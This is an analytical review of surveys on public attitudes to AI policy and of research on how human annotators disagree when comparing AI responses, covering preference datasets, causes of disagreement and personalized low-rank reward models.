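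Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. In a July survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans more, and 39% neither. But Republicans and Democrats already differ in familiar ways that the parties could build on. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which covers the AP-NORC poll, Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with countries like China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm.

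### How opinions about AI fit together

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Republicans and Democrats had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits, but Democrats consistently gave stronger support to policies for dealing with them. This difference may explain why party matters on some questions about AI and not on others.

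Many of those policies, such as higher corporate taxes, a stronger safety net and wage subsidies, came from older economic debates. Officials' views on them may depend more on their views about government than on anything to do with AI. But old economic disputes do not explain everything, because Democrats were also more supportive of rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair. The Annenberg survey found the same contrast among the public, with a 5-point party gap on AI's expected impact and a 22-point gap on regulation.

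Democratic and Republican officials also moved closer on regulation between the two surveys. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. This halved the gap from 32 points to 16 in the year when ChatGPT became widely known. A new technology can bring the parties closer, at least for a while.

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, studied how answers depend on one another, using a June 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany. Their method, a Bayesian network, draws arrows between answers. The answers with arrows pointing to a given answer are its parents, and the probability of any complete set of answers is:

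P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Suppose that the only parents of support for AI laws are a person's voting intention and opinion of the EU's AI rules. Once a researcher knows those two answers, learning how interested the person is in AI doesn't improve the prediction of their support, unless the researcher also learns about something that depends on that support. A researcher can't tell from an ordinary correlation whether interest is related to support only through the other two answers.

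Cremaschi and colleagues found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people considered the EU's rules adequate and on their political alignment. Awareness of the rules depended mainly on whether people looked for information about AI. Opinions were also related to one another differently among people who saw AI as a risk than among people who saw it as an opportunity.

The network does not show how many dimensions underlie these opinions, because many links can come from one dimension. If a single latent factor, such as trust in technology, influenced every answer, a network that omitted it would need arrows between many of the answers. Cremaschi and colleagues also ruled out arrows from opinions about AI to political preferences before fitting the model, so their results cannot show whether views on AI affect how people vote.

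Factor analysis addresses the number of dimensions more directly. In 2020 the psychologists Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway used it to develop a questionnaire on attitudes to AI with a small British sample, and got separate scales for positive and negative attitudes. Somebody can score high on both, for example by expecting AI to cure diseases but also destroy privacy. Part of the separation may come from the wording, since some people tend to agree with any statement. But the Annenberg results also suggest that hopes and fears vary separately. In the spring, 72% of heavy users and 31% of non-users expected AI to benefit medical research, a far bigger gap than on any of the harms in the table above.

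### Political coalitions on AI

In 2025 a Republican tax and spending bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. As Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues explain in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, states that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal funding for broadband and AI infrastructure. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision.

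That vote is good evidence that the moratorium had become politically untenable, but almost no evidence of how senators differ on AI. NOMINATE would leave out such a lopsided vote. Senators also agreed less than the result suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

People at opposite ends of the AI debate could also take the same side, as members at both extremes of Congress sometimes do. For example, people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up might both condemn a company that takes a middle course. This would not show which policy either group likes best.

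### What people want from AI output

Views on AI policy are different from preferences about how an AI system should behave. Someone may want the law to require safety tests and still want an assistant that answers medical questions frankly, while someone who opposes regulation may choose a very cautious assistant for her children. None of the American polls above included questions about what an assistant should refuse, how warm it should be or how it should handle political arguments.

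For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024 how important four features were when choosing an AI service, on a scale from 1 (not at all important) to 7 (very important). The standard deviation in the table measures how widely answers spread around the average.

| Feature | US average | US standard deviation | German average | German standard deviation |
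|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable results | 6.02 | 1.28 | 5.14 | 1.66 |
| Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 1.68 | 5.29 | 1.75 |
| Reducing bias between groups | 5.54 | 1.61 | 4.75 | 1.71 |
| Promoting positive social values | 4.55 | 1.78 | 4.43 | 1.69 |

Americans disagreed least about accuracy and most about whether AI should promote an ideal picture of society. Some of this difference comes from the scale, because the average of 6.02 for accuracy left little room for higher answers. In Germany, answers varied about equally for all four features.

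Supporters of the Democrats in the US and the Greens in Germany considered all four features more important than other people did. Across the two countries, after accounting for other characteristics, women rated preventing harmful content about half a point higher than men did, and reducing bias about a third of a point higher. Both gender differences were larger in the US.

People who strongly support free speech often oppose content moderation on social media, but in this survey they were slightly more likely to want AI services to prevent harmful content and reduce bias. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard AI output as equivalent to human speech. If so, a person's views on social media moderation are a poor guide to how restrictive that person wants an AI assistant to be.

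These ratings cannot show whether preferences are single-peaked. A high rating for safety shows that a person cares about it, but not what level of caution they like best or how they would rank the alternatives. Two people could both rate safety 7 and disagree about whether an assistant should explain how to pick a lock. The survey also did not ask respondents to give up any accuracy or helpfulness for safety. To find out what people would choose, researchers have to show them actual responses and ask which they prefer.

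## What annotators disagree about when they compare AI responses

When people compare AI responses, they disagree most often about style, especially length and layout. They also disagree about refusals, what an unclear request meant and, to some extent, values. Annotators can only disagree about differences between the responses they see, so the number of dimensions of disagreement that researchers find depends partly on which responses they offer. Some choices may not reflect a settled preference.

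### Two datasets that record who chose what

Many preference datasets do not record which annotator made which choice, so it is unclear whether two conflicting choices came from two people or from one. Two large public datasets do record this. The first is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people talked with 21 AI models. Each person was asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something connected to their values and two about something controversial where they live. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two answers per turn for the participant to score.

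The second dataset, Community Alignment, comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). Annotators in five countries chose their favorite of four responses, all from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers prompted the model to write several responses at once that "represent diverse values", and in the first turn they added one ordinary response. They told annotators to go by their own opinion, not by what the company might want.

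| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | November–December 2023 | April–May and September–October 2025 |
| People | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Comparisons (sets of responses judged) | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts | Participants wrote their own | Some shared, some written by annotators; 2,582 have at least 10 annotators |
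| Responses | From 21 models, limited to about 50 words | From one model, mostly written to differ in values |
| Answer recorded | A score from 1 to 100 for each response | One favorite |

Neither dataset allows a direct test of whether people's preferences among responses are single-peaked. PRISM participants in effect ranked up to four responses, but different participants seldom saw the same ones. In Community Alignment, many people judged the same responses, but each chose only a favorite.

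Kirk and colleagues found in PRISM that preferences differed even among people who opened with nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, so disagreement is not just a result of people asking about different things. Among Americans, the most popular model had a 45% chance of getting the top score against three others picked at random, compared with 25% if people had no preference among models. The researchers conclude that no single model should be expected to satisfy everyone. There could still be a Condorcet winner, since such a model need not be many people's first choice.

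### Why annotators disagree about the same pair

In two other datasets, several annotators judged every pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts a pair as a disagreement if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this count, annotators disagreed on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

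The researchers read 100 disagreements from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. The last two columns show how often each cause occurred among disagreements.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear task | Different readings of the request | Asked to act as a database server, one response describes itself and the other waits for a command | 20% | 22% |
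| Style | Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | A numbered list or sections with headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | More or less physics in an explanation of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
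| Refusals | Capabilities | Calling a garbled sum impossible or trying to solve it | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and broken output | Two faulty answers about number theory | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160% in each dataset because a disagreement can have several causes. Errors contributed to at most a quarter of disagreements, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste. Their conclusion is plausible, but assigning causes took some guesswork. When three of the researchers independently labeled another 50 disagreements from each dataset, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

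Ten causes of disagreement could reduce to fewer than ten dimensions. If the people who like long answers are also the ones who like headings, one dimension covers both preferences. Responses can be ordered by length or complexity, so it makes sense to ask whether somebody has one favorite length. Nonsense poems and different readings of an unclear request have no obvious order.

A reward model's scores can fail to show developers which choices annotators disagreed about. When the researchers trained a Bradley–Terry model on the majority's choices in MultiPref, it gave the response it scored higher an average 79% chance of being preferred where annotators agreed and 80% where they disagreed.

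### Features that predict choices

Reading disagreements by hand is slow, and researchers may find mainly what they expect. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, automated the search. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and, for each pair of responses, subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds each of these differences from a few features. The network could use 32 features in each dataset and used about four per pair.

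To find out what a feature meant, they had a language model compare five pairs in which it was strong and describe it in words, such as "uses emojis". They kept a description only if a second model could use it to recognize the feature in other pairs. Then they estimated how each feature affected people's choices:

Pr(first response wins) = σ(α + β_j·z_j + γ·ℓ)

Here z_j is how much more of feature j the first response has than the second, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ turns the total into a probability. The size of β_j measures how much feature j matters when the two responses are equally long.

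The features predicted choices fairly well. On the researchers' measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from anonymous models, the features scored 0.700 and a full reward model scored 0.716. The features achieved 0.200/0.216, or 93%, of the reward model's gain over chance. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments, they achieved only 30%. The average over five datasets was 67%. The researchers excluded questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems.

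The researchers chose to use 32 features, so that number doesn't show how many dimensions annotators disagree along. When they allowed 128 features, they got 72 distinct ones from Community Alignment instead of 24, although prediction across the datasets did not improve. More importantly, the features describe differences between responses rather than between people. If everybody preferred direct answers, directness would predict choices very well without dividing anyone. Some features do divide people, and in Community Alignment individual annotators differed most over whether they liked lists or paragraphs.

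### Opposite tastes in different datasets

The same feature can help a response in one dataset and hurt it in another. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered it by 14 points. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena, but annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM disliked jokes. Reddit users liked a critical tone that stressed harms, but Community Alignment annotators disliked it.

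These contrasts matter to developers who mix datasets, because the conflicting preferences may cancel out. They are weaker evidence about disagreement between people, since each dataset has its own participants, prompts and models. Movva and colleagues found that the refusals LMArena voters punished were often refusals of toxic requests. These voters write their own requests, and someone who asks for toxic material presumably wants it. The same person might prefer a refusal when judging a stranger's request.

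An average preference can also misrepresent people's values. In Community Alignment, responses did 34 points worse when they mentioned environmental sustainability, although about three-quarters of the annotators who gave a political position were centrist or left-leaning. This is probably because the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. The model had been told to write responses with diverse values, and annotators disliked getting environmental advice they had not asked for.

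In PRISM, participants on average disliked responses that asserted definite opinions (by 8 points) and responses that declined to give any personal opinion on a controversial topic (by 14), and they liked a neutral, formal tone (by 9). These averages are consistent with preferences that peak in the middle of an axis from silence to advocacy, but they cannot establish that individual preferences have this shape. A balanced answer could beat each alternative by 55% to 45% and still be the last choice of 45% of people, whose preferences would then not be single-peaked on that axis.

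### The five-country survey

Before building Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues ran a survey that came closer to measuring preferences along a chosen axis. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts, drawn at random from 60 everyday requests such as "Help me talk to my mom" or "What are some productivity hacks?", and chose a favorite from four short responses to each.

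One of the four was Llama 3.3 70B's default response to the request. The researchers selected the other three by hand, choosing two that expressed opposite values and one that was balanced. For about 70% of the prompts, the opposite values came from one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions: traditional versus secular-rational, or survival versus self-expression. The remaining prompts contrasted individualism with collectivism, or traditional with progressive gender roles.

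The researchers gave a choice 1 point if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented. A person's score on each of the two dimensions was the average over their choices. In every country, the scores formed a single cluster around the balanced position, but a substantial share of people fell in each of the four quadrants. The countries looked much alike, even though the same dimensions separate countries well in the World Values Survey. This is probably because requests for travel tips and party toasts don't bring out national differences over religion or authority.

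Then 21 AI models answered the same prompts, and another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer leaned to either side of the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models' scores were in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. Only 41% of people's scores were in the region the models covered. The models' scores were somewhat more spread out in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved toward traditional and survival values.

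The gap between people and models is probably smaller than that 41% implies, because the main analysis excludes every case where people chose the default response. Americans picked the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The default usually leaned toward secular-rational or self-expression values, as the 21 models did. When the researchers counted these choices, people's scores shifted toward self-expression, although many people in each country still leaned toward survival values. Excluding the default can be justified because it gave people two options on one side and only one on the other.

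### Why a cluster in the middle does not show single-peaked preferences

A bell-shaped spread of scores shows where people's average choices lie. It does not show that individuals like the middle, or that their preferences fall away steadily from a favorite point. Suppose that nobody ever picks a balanced response, and that each person chooses between the two extremes by flipping a coin. With four choices per person, the scores would be:

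| Score | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people | 6% | 25% | 38% | 25% | 6% |

The average scores form a bell centered on "balanced" although nobody chose a balanced response. These people might even rank the balanced response last every time, and then none of their rankings would be single-peaked on the axis from one extreme to the other. The survey did not collect second choices, so this cannot be ruled out for people who chose an extreme. Anyone who picked the balanced response has a single-peaked ranking of the three responses, because the middle one is not last. The share of balanced choices on each prompt is therefore more informative than the spread of average scores.

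Four choices per dimension is realistic. About 14 of a person's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, or seven each if they were evenly divided. Excluding the prompts where they chose the default response, the typical American made fewer than three choices on each dimension and the typical Indian made between four and five. With so few choices, scores would cluster around the middle, with some in every quadrant, even if people picked at random among the three remaining responses.

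Chance therefore explains some, and perhaps much, of the spread among people. The models' scores varied less partly because each one averaged answers to all the prompts. But random answers would have centered the models on the balanced position too, so chance doesn't explain their lean toward one quadrant. It also appears not to explain all of people's differences over values. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that annotators' taste for cultural or spiritual reflections varied with their politics far more than chance would explain.

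### How the responses on offer limit what researchers can find

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. PRISM limited responses to about 50 words, partly to keep length from influencing the scores. Choices between equally long responses don't show how long people want answers to be, so a study of PRISM could miss the most common dispute in the other two datasets, even with perfect data on every participant.

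How researchers generate responses matters as much. PRISM's values-guided conversations and Community Alignment both told people to talk about something important to them, yet Movva and colleagues found different features in the two datasets. PRISM's responses, which 21 models produced independently, differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the subject at all. Community Alignment's responses differed more in content, such as whether they offered practical steps or a change of mindset.

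An experiment by Zhang, Milli and colleagues isolates the effect. They paired PRISM's opening prompts with three sets of responses: ordinary ones from a single model, PRISM's original ones from 21 models, and ones a single model generated together when prompted to represent diverse values. They used GPT-4o instead of human annotators, and it always chose the response closest to a given value. They then trained a Llama model on these choices and tested how often its answers expressed that value more strongly than before this training. A result of 50% means the training made no difference. The table gives results for the smaller of two Llama models, trained with direct preference optimization, a common method that trains a model on chosen and rejected responses.

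| Value the judge preferred | Ordinary responses, one model | Original responses, 21 models | Deliberately diverse responses, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The judge applied the same preference in all three columns, but ordinary responses varied too little to give it much choice. On the survey's everyday prompts, a set of four ordinary responses included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking for diverse values raised this to 60%. Adding more models helped much less, because most models' responses lean the same way.

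So a low-dimensional result from an ordinary preference dataset may mean only that the responses were alike. Conversely, responses written to be diverse can create disagreements that would hardly arise in normal use, as the unwanted environmental advice suggests. Roll-call votes have the same limitation, because they record disagreement only over the proposals put to a vote. For a developer, the useful number is how many dimensions separate people over the versions of a model it might release, and a dataset can show that only if its responses differ in the ways those versions would.

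### Differences between groups

Differences between groups of raters give some idea of whether one scale could account for the disagreement. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rate five responses on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings. The prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety training so that raters would see some offensive ones.

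The qualities that participants rated differently depended on which demographic groups were compared. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did, but the two groups did not clearly differ on the other qualities. Conservatives rated responses as 28% more sensitive and 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Black participants rated responses as 58% more sensitive and 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Participants in their fifties rated responses as 41% less helpful than the youngest group did. These percentages come from a regression and probably refer to odds, not to points on the rating scale.

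The groups that differ on toxicity are not the ones that differ on emotional awareness, so a single scale from lenient to strict raters would not easily explain these differences. But group membership leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. Among women, men, liberals, conservatives, Black participants and White participants, agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study found that raters disagreed in 85% of cases, a figure that is high partly because it counts any difference on a five-point scale. Three raters answering at random would disagree in 96% of cases.

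### Choices without a settled preference

Some of the remaining disagreement may not reflect genuine preferences. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that developers should check whether annotators hold real preferences before deciding how to combine them. It distinguishes genuine preferences from what Converse called nonattitudes, from preferences people construct on the spot, and from mistakes caused by the task.

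The researchers' most direct evidence comes from PRISM participants who happened to rate the same response to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases, the ratings were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point slider. One person rated a model's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as nonattitudes, mostly because the content gave people little to have a preference about. They classified 14 as constructed preferences, including a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person rated 87 and 54. That person may have considered the answer fair one time and evasive the next.

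These proportions do not apply to PRISM as a whole, because the researchers picked out the inconsistent cases. Some of the inconsistencies may arise because participants scored several responses side by side, and a greeting might deserve a lower score next to a better one. That would make the slider a poor measure of absolute quality without making the person's ranking unstable.

Wording can change people's ratings even when they aren't comparing responses. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of prompts that meant the same thing. About 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in different words. Inattention probably doesn't explain all of these differences, because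 the dataset excluded people who failed attention checks.

As in political surveys, researchers could mistake this kind of instability for extra dimensions of disagreement. It also complicates the claim that most disagreements come from taste. If one annotator picks at random between a long answer and a short one, and another picks the other answer, a researcher reading the answers later will probably conclude that they disagreed about length. Showing annotators about 5% of the items twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, would give a rough estimate of how often this happens. Repeating items would not detect cases where annotators consistently mean different things by the same word. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, their ratings can conflict every time even if they want the same thing from an AI.

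## How many hidden factors explain differences between annotators

Nobody has yet reliably counted the dimensions along which real annotators differ. Several methods describe each person's taste with a few hidden factors, but their best results come from simulated users whose tastes researchers built from a few factors. In the most careful test on real people, giving each person their own weights predicted choices no better than using the same weights for everybody. In a narrower test, personal weights on one feature, whether a response uses lists or paragraphs, gave a small gain. Neither test included a check for single peaks, and in models of this kind, someone who likes a middle level of a feature can easily look like someone who doesn't care about it.

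### How a low-rank reward model works

A reward model first turns a response into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 4,096 of them) that represents its content. An ordinary reward model then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, which gives one score for everybody. A low-rank reward model gives each person a separate score but builds all the scores from the same few ingredients. Person u's reward for a response with embedding e is:

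reward = e · V w_u

V contains K directions that all users share. Each direction is a way of scoring responses, for example by length or formality. The K numbers in w_u are person u's weights on those directions, and "low-rank" means that K is small. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two responses' rewards determines how likely the person is to choose one over the other. Researchers see only the choices and estimate the directions and weights from them, so the directions are latent factors without names. Once they have the directions, they need to learn only K numbers about a new person instead of 4,096.

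Suppose K is 1 and the single direction measures length. A long response scores 3 on it and a short one scores 1. Priya likes detail and has a weight of 1, so her rewards are 3 and 1, and the model gives her an 88% chance of choosing the long response. Tom likes brevity and has a weight of −1, so his rewards are −3 and −1, and the model gives him an 88% chance of choosing the short one. If weights could not be negative, the best fit for Tom would be a weight of 0, which would make him indifferent between the two responses. The model would need a second direction that measures brevity to capture his preference.

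K can be larger than the number of dimensions of disagreement. If weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, K directions allow at most K − 1 dimensions of disagreement. If weights can be negative, K may also include tastes that everybody shares. For example, if Priya and Tom value accuracy equally and disagree only about length, the model still needs two directions.

### Tests with real and simulated people

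*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses weights of the first kind, which can't be negative and add up to 1. It estimates the directions from one group of users. For each new user, it then learns only the weights, from a few comparisons. The table compares its accuracy with that of a single reward model for everybody. The last row comes from a different method, described below.

| Test | Who made the choices | One model for everybody | Personal weights |
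|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, PersonalLLM (most diverse setting) | 2,000 simulated users | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| LoRe, summaries of Reddit posts, 100 comparisons per rater | 40 real raters | 60.0% | 65.6% |
| LoRe, the same summaries, 150 comparisons per rater | 40 real raters | 63.7% | 66.5% |
| LoRe, PRISM | 1,286 real participants | 62.5% | 71.0% (now in doubt) |
| Decomposed Reward Models | Five categories of a benchmark | 71.4% | 90.0% |

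The simulated users in the first row are random blends of ten existing reward models, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. LoRe assumes this same structure, so its success there is evidence that the fitting procedure works, but not that real people differ in this way. The Reddit results are better evidence that raters differ. But the advantage of personal weights fell from 5.6 percentage points to 2.8 when each rater used for training supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100, so part of the 5.6-point advantage may come from a poorly fitted shared model.

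Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, allow negative weights. They start from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, and look for the few factors that best reproduce it. This requires many people to judge the same pairs, which PRISM participants seldom did, so the researchers had language models play the participants and supply 50 judgments for each prompt. Using more than six factors helped little in these simulated data. This result doesn't show how many factors divide real PRISM participants, because the number may reflect how a language model imitates people. The number also depends on how much data each simulated user supplied (40 answers in this test).

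Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers. The method learned each volunteer's weights from 15 comparisons. Each volunteer then made 15 more comparisons between GPT-4o's ordinary response and a personalized version of it. They chose the personalized version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). However, no volunteer compared a response tailored to them with one tailored to another volunteer. If most people liked the same changes, the volunteers could have preferred the personalized versions even if their tastes did not differ.

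A third method does not use annotators' identities. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took about 550,000 comparisons and subtracted the embedding of each rejected response from that of the chosen one. They then looked for the directions in which these differences varied most, and called the result Decomposed Reward Models. Like the features that Movva and colleagues found, these directions describe differences between responses rather than between annotators.

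The "users" in the tests of Decomposed Reward Models are categories of benchmark questions, such as humor or scientific rigor. With five examples from a category, a weighted mix of 100 directions raised average accuracy from 71.4% to 90.0% for the smaller of two reward models. But a mix of 100 random directions reached 84.8%, so most of the gain did not depend on the method's choice of directions. For the larger model, random directions did slightly worse than the ordinary reward model, and the method's directions did clearly better than both.

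### Separating shared taste from personal taste

A personal weight mixes what somebody has in common with everybody else and what sets that person apart. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, separate the two by writing each person's weights as a sum:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here w̄ is shared by everyone and δ_u is person u's departure from it. Both can be negative. After fitting the model, the researchers set every δ_u to zero and measure how much held-out accuracy changes. If the δ_u terms capture real differences in taste, accuracy should fall.

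They applied this to 1,029 PRISM participants, with a median of 15 test pairs each, and to 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment, with a median of 225. The embeddings came from Skywork, an existing reward model. On Community Alignment, the new model was 3 percentage points more accurate than Skywork, which was right 64% of the time. The gain was about the same from K = 1 to K = 20. Setting the personal part to zero changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. The personal part made almost no difference on PRISM either.

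Eldagla and colleagues tried several ways to make personal differences easier to detect. Their fitting procedure penalizes large values of δ_u, but neither removing that penalty nor looking only at the 37 Community Alignment annotators with at least 250 pairs helped. They also learned personal weights for 60 people the model had not seen before. With 5 comparisons per person, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the shared weights alone, and with 50 it was still 0.5 points lower.

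A result of zero could also mean that the method can't detect personal differences, so the researchers tested it on data with known differences. They created 60 artificial personas with known tastes, who had opposite preferences on 37% of the response pairs. A persona's own direction predicted its held-out choices 40 percentage points better than another persona's direction did, averaged over four runs. The researchers also took PRISM's real responses and divided the participants into two artificial groups with opposite tastes. The table shows held-out accuracy, with the first row taken from a single run.

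| Data | Each user's own direction | One direction for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial personas | 91% | 52% |
| PRISM responses, opposite tastes planted | 88% | 57% |
| PRISM responses, nothing planted | 54% | 57% |

These checks show that 15 comparisons per person can be enough to find a large difference, but not that the method would detect a subtle one. The planted difference in the second row was half as large as the typical total difference between two responses, and the only other strength reported was eight times greater. Even among the artificial personas, the method matched only about half to their own direction. Eldagla and colleagues caution that their result applies only to one embedding model, two datasets and the data available per person, and they do not rule out individual preferences that are weaker or that the embedding represents in another way.

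The result counts against the idea that these annotators form large camps that want opposite things on most prompts. They may still have firm opinions that don't carry over from one prompt to the next. Someone may always want frank medical answers and cautious legal ones without preferring frankness in general, and a model of general directions would not capture this. Many citizens hold political opinions of this kind.

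Even the shared direction depends on the dataset it was learned from. The direction learned from PRISM predicted only 60% of choices in Community Alignment, compared with 64% for Skywork's own scores and 71% for the direction learned from Community Alignment itself. The researchers also tried to identify what the shared direction measures by comparing it with directions for concepts such as confidence and formatting. They derived each concept's direction from pairs of responses that a language model wrote to differ in that concept. When two language models wrote pairs for "repetition", the resulting directions pointed partly opposite ways, so names for latent factors may be unreliable.

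### The error in LoRe's published results

While using LoRe for comparison, Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in its released code. The code stored each chosen response as plain text but each rejected one as a list, which added brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen response by punctuation alone. Fixing the bug lowered accuracy on held-out choices from about 98% to about 59%, the same as for the underlying reward model. Eldagla and colleagues report that LoRe's developers told them the bug had affected the published accuracies.

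The 71.0% published for PRISM is therefore not good evidence that personal weights help. It is unclear whether the Reddit results have the same problem. On corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe did about 3 points worse than the underlying reward model. It fitted 99.5% of the training choices but predicted only 61% of new ones, which suggests it had largely memorized individual comparisons.

### Personal weights on a single feature

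Movva and colleagues found lasting differences between Community Alignment annotators. In their model of how features affect choices, they gave each annotator a separate weight on each feature and estimated how much the weights varied. Annotators differed most over paragraphs versus lists, where the weights had a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next most divisive feature. Most annotators preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

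The researchers then tested whether knowing an annotator's weight on this feature improves prediction. They fitted a general model to the less active half of the annotators, then adjusted that one weight for each of the other annotators using up to 16 of their conversations. This improved AUC on the remaining conversations by up to 1.1%. AUC measures how well a model separates pairs that the first response won from pairs that it lost.

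This small gain and the zero gain that Eldagla and colleagues found could both be right. The simplest reason is that a real difference between people may hardly affect overall accuracy. Suppose layout matters in one pair in ten. Personal weights would then help mainly on those pairs for the 18% of annotators who like paragraphs, which is 1.8% of all choices. If accuracy on those choices rose from 40% to 60%, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.36 percentage points, not much more than the ±0.19 points of variation in the Reward Basis Decomposition result.

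The two studies also measured different things. AUC can improve even if no predicted choice changes. If a model lowers the probability it gives to a list from 80% to 60% for an annotator who prefers paragraphs, it still predicts the list, so its accuracy stays the same. But lowering the probability in a doubtful case like this can raise its AUC.

Reward Basis Decomposition also had the harder estimation task. Movva and colleagues found their features by comparing responses, without using anybody's choices, and then estimated one weight per person. Reward Basis Decomposition had to learn the directions from the choices. With K = 8, that means estimating 32,768 numbers for the directions alone from roughly 27,000 training pairs. With K = 1, it could only strengthen, weaken or reverse a person's general taste, so it could not represent someone who agrees with everyone else except about lists.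 The embedding may matter as well, because training a reward model on average preferences does little to preserve information relevant only to a minority.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, also show that well-chosen features make individual tastes easier to learn. They had a language model propose ten dimensions for moral dilemmas, such as privacy and respect for tradition, and ten for movies, such as emotional depth. They then fitted a separate model to each participant's 20 choices. Among participants who only made choices, the ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas (153 people) and 6.8 for movies (152 people).

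Those gains do not show how much people differ, because the study did not compare individual models with one shared by everybody. If all the participants liked emotional movies, adding a dimension for emotional depth would still improve each person's model. AI responses may also be harder to describe with named dimensions. Ten captured about 15% of the variation among dilemmas and among movies, but fifteen captured only 6% of the variation among AI responses.

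### Whether annotators fall into a few types

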